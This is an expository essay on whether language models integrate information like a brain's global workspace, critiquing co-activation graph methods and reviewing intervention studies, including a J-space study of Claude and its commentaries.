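In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, Shanahan asks how an animal brings everything it knows to bear on a new situation. He calls this cognitive integration. One of his examples is Betty, a crow who bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket out of a tube. She apparently combined two kinds of experience she had not connected before, bending materials and using tools to get food. In Shanahan's terms, the brain processes behind them formed a new coalition.

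Connecting every process directly to every other one it might need would take too many fibres. Shanahan proposes that brains instead have a connective core, a small set of hub regions with rich connections to each other and to the rest of the brain. Activity in the core can spread widely and activate the processes relevant to the situation. Two processes without a direct connection can influence each other through it. Because the core has limited capacity, coalitions of processes compete for it. The winning coalition blocks the others and controls behaviour until another replaces it.

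This builds on global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's 1988 theory of consciousness. According to Baars, many specialized processes work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Shanahan explains in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity* that he wanted to know how any brain, including a bird's, could implement such a workspace. He and a team of bird anatomists assembled a wiring map of the pigeon brain and found a connective core there too.

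Shanahan's argument depends on the brain's wiring. He contrasts the brain with the Internet, where data can take many routes between two computers, so a map of the cables is poor evidence of how information flows. In a brain, one region can influence another directly only if a fibre connects them, so a map of the fibres is good evidence of where information can go. But the map alone isn't enough to determine whether integration takes place. In one of Shanahan's simulations, coalitions formed and broke up in a small-world network that had no connective core.

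To show something similar in a language model, researchers would need evidence that groups of units supply different content and compete with each other, and that the winning content changes what other groups compute. A correlation matrix does not record content or the direction of influence.

### Neurons that share an input

Before the nonlinearity, hidden neuron $i$ has the value $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $x$ is the vector that the whole MLP block reads from the residual stream, $w_i$ contains the neuron's weights and $b_i$ is a constant. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $x$ over many tokens, the covariance of two neurons is

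$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = w_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_j$$

The correlation between two linear neurons that receive the same input $x$ depends only on the distribution of $x$ and each neuron's weights, not on any effect of one neuron on the other. The neurons don't even need to use the same coordinates. If one has a positive weight on only the first coordinate of $x$, the other has a positive weight on only the second, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, then the neurons also have a correlation of 0.6. This is known as the common-input problem, where units can correlate because they respond to the same source, without exchanging anything.

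Neurons in the same layer of a transformer can be correlated, but they cannot influence each other while the model processes a token, because they all compute their values from the same vector in the same step. Such influence is hard to rule out between correlated regions in a brain recording. Whatever a transformer neuron adds to the residual stream reaches only later layers at that token and, through the attention heads in those layers, later tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes depth and token position as a transformer's two time dimensions. When a model generates text, a neuron can also affect later processing through the tokens the model chooses.

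Paths through the single-layer graphs of Zheng and colleagues and of Deng and Jin are therefore not routes for information. A graph that spans several layers contains some possible routes, but most of its paths are not routes. While the model reads a fixed text, information can travel along a path from A through B to C, with each unit in a different layer, only if B's layer is between the other two. If the layers are in random order, the chance of this is one in three, and the chance that a path with three edges is a possible route is one in twelve. Measures such as global efficiency also include the paths that information cannot travel along.

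### One driver and five followers

A small example shows how misleading the graph measures can be. One unit, the driver, takes random values, and five followers copy it. All 15 pairs among the six units have a correlation of 1, so the correlation graph is complete. Its clustering coefficient, average path length and global efficiency are all 1, the best possible values for integration, even though the followers only copy the driver.

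The actual wiring has five connections, all leading away from the driver. If we calculate efficiency from these directed connections and count unreachable pairs as 0, only 5 of the 30 ordered pairs contribute, and the result is 0.17. Each follower receives input only from the driver, so no unit combines information from different sources.

Noise makes little difference to this result. If each follower adds its own noise with the same variance as the driver's signal, the followers correlate with the driver at 0.71 and with each other at 0.5, so any cut-off below 0.5 still gives a complete graph. If the researchers did not record the driver, they would see ten edges between the followers, none of which corresponds to a connection.

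Partial correlation can remove the correlations that a shared driver produces between the units it drives, provided that the researchers recorded the driver. But it can also create false edges where integration occurs. Suppose a unit adds two independent inputs. The inputs are uncorrelated, but after controlling for their sum, they have a partial correlation of −1, because for a fixed sum, one must fall whenever the other rises. For hidden neurons in one layer, controlling for the whole residual stream would leave nothing to correlate, since that vector determines all their values.

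### Why high participation does not show merging

A unit with edges to several communities may be combining information from them, but a shared cue can produce exactly the same graph. In the table below, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $p$ are independent signals with equal variance, and every unit in a community has the same activity.

| | Activity in the three communities | Activity of unit U | Correlation of U with each community | Correlation between communities |
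|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cue | $a+p$, $b+p$, $c+p$ | $p$ | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Merging | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $a+b+c$ | 0.58 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.55, both cases give three separate communities and one unit, U, with edges to all of them. If the communities are the same size, U's participation coefficient is 2/3, the maximum for three communities. In the first case, $p$ might be the presence of a full stop, which all the communities respond to. U then contains no information about $a$, $b$ or $c$. In the second case, U's value depends on all three.

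Even the second case does not show that U receives anything from the communities. U may read the three signals directly from the residual stream, as the members of the communities do. Later layers may also not use U's output, in which case the sum has no effect on the model's answer.

### What co-activation is good for

The main advantage of co-activation is that it takes little computation. Researchers can record every unit while a model reads a collection of texts, then compute all the correlations from that one recording. Interventions take far more computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 430,080 hidden neurons in the 30 layers that Shilov and colleagues studied, so ablating each neuron once would take 430,080 runs for a single prompt. Single ablations would still miss many neurons that can replace each other, like most of the six that favour a vowel after "an". Ablating every pair would take about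 92 billion runs per prompt.

Statistical grouping can narrow a model's many neurons and attention heads to a manageable list of candidates for integration. It can also provide evidence against some forms of integration. If two communities are never active in the same text, the model is probably not combining what they represent.

The candidates have to be better than random ones, though, and the small communities that Shilov and colleagues built from activity alone were no better than shuffled ones. Co-activation may work better for finding the large groups that respond to a subject or a language, but researchers would have to test this the same way.

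### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. They simulated the processor and recorded all 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games.

In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs correlated only weakly, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would be active together. Weak correlations between pairs can therefore occur alongside strong coordination in a larger group.

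Next, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, much as Liu and colleagues reduced a language model's activity to a few networks. Some of the components closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These components match real signals but reveal little about what the processor computes. The clock is an example of a common input, because it times activity across the chip without carrying any of the data.

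Granger causality correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But during one of the games, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Interventions could mislead too. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, but a researcher might conclude from the removals that some are "Donkey Kong" transistors.

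Neuroscientists face two gaps, one between association and necessity and another between necessity and mechanism. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates both with a parable in which a neuropsychologist objects that network interactions cannot show which parts of a computer are necessary. She examines computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that video output requires the video card, but she still cannot explain how the computer works. Dynamic causal modelling is one attempt to close the second gap.

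Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too readily from a processor to a brain. They also suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Isolating a single operation is easier in language models because researchers can write prompts that differ in only one decision, as Han and colleagues did with their minimal pairs.

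### Changing one community and measuring the others

To test whether one community passes information to another, researchers would change the activity of the first and measure the second while the rest of the model runs normally. The second community has to be in a later layer, or the change cannot reach it while the model reads a fixed text. Replacing the first community's activity with its activity on another text would be better than setting it to zero, because this keeps the values within their normal range.

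Any large change is likely to disturb the later layers, so the experiment needs to perturb comparison sets as well. These should match the first community in size, as in the control suggested for the lesions of Liu and colleagues, and perturbing them should change the residual stream by the same amount. If the second community responded much more to perturbing the first community than to perturbing the matched sets, this would be good evidence that the first specifically influences the second.

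This still shows only transmission. Integration requires something further along to depend on several communities together. One could change communities A and B separately and together, and calculate the interaction in a downstream unit's activity $y$:

$$I = y(A',B') - y(A',B) - y(A,B') + y(A,B)$$

Here $A'$ and $B'$ are the changed versions. Suppose each community supplies one bit, which the change flips from 0 to 1. If the downstream unit computes the exclusive-or of the bits, $I$ is −2. If the unit is active when either bit is 1, $I$ is −1, even though the two communities may only be redundant. If the unit adds the bits, $I$ is 0, although the unit's output depends on both. A nonzero interaction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for integration. The researchers also need to know what output to expect if the model has combined the contents.

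He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test that does this. One part of their model has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. In the first text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ask where the football is and run the model on the first text, but replace the message from the first part with its message from the second text. The answer then depends on what the receiving part does:

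| What the receiving part does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Forwards an answer that the other part has already computed | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own information about where Bill is | Hospital |

In an initial check on four small networks built either to forward or to combine, the test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases. The main model, a language model with 6.9 million parameters, has separate modules that can communicate only through a shared workspace. In four trained versions of it, replacing the message produced the combined answer 97% of the time, compared with 0.4% without the replacement.

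The experiments also show why ablation alone is not enough. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. The models gave the same results on accuracy, ablation and an ordinary message swap, yet one forwarded answers and the other combined information. In another design, where the modules had a second route for communication, setting the workspace to zero made it look almost unnecessary, but replacing the message showed that the model was using it.

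These models are much simpler than a commercial language model, and He and Wu knew which module had which facts. Communities found through co-activation have no such boundaries. Information can bypass them through the residual stream, and researchers would first have to find out what each one represents. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* reports the closest experiment among the co-activation studies, a joint change to concept and relation groups.

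### A global workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used interventions to look for a global workspace in its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They did not start from units that are active together. Instead, they looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

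$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$J_\ell$ is the average effect, over a thousand texts, of a small change in layer $\ell$'s residual stream at token $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later token $t'$. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The team uses "J-space" to mean the part of the activity that such small sets of directions can describe.

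The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer, and its directions are spread over ordinary units. A graph of correlations between units would therefore mostly reflect the rest of the variance. If the J-space is the model's workspace, it might not appear in that graph as a set of hubs.

To test for broadcast, the team swapped one direction for another and asked different questions. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Swapping in an answer the model had already computed could not have this effect, because the same swap has to produce a city for one question and a language for another. Across 16 kinds of question, the swap made the expected answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were most common where the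 original concept had been weak in the J-space.

The researchers also tested unspoken intermediate steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, but it answered 6 after they replaced the unspoken "spider" with "ant". In 90 such problems, they estimated the direction for the intermediate concept by another method and split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variance, did so in 28%, falling to 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

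Some of the model's behavior did not depend on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space during a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named a French author, but continued the text in fluent Spanish.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues included the control for depth that was missing from the work on the synergistic core. They removed the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best copied J-space content from one token to another. The model could then report a concept they had planted in its activity only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce this rate.

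There is also some evidence of competition. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours displaced the animals within a few words.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In the external commentary on that paper, he accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

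Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). But they say that "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, remains to be fully demonstrated. Later experiments with blends of two country names came closer to demonstrating it. Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, while layers from about a third of the way through the model settled sharply on one. Recurrent loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache note that the transformer's successive layers, and the tokens it generates, may partly make up for the lack of such loops.

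Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a more basic objection in the same collection of commentaries. They accept that some representations are available for reports and reasoning, but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single unified system. The method selects J-space directions that have a large effect on later words, and they could have that effect for many separate reasons. A workspace in Baars's sense also connects specialized modules, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that Claude has such modules. Communities from co-activation studies would be natural candidates, but they would have to do specialized work of their own, respond when the contents of the J-space change, and be able to change those contents in later layers.
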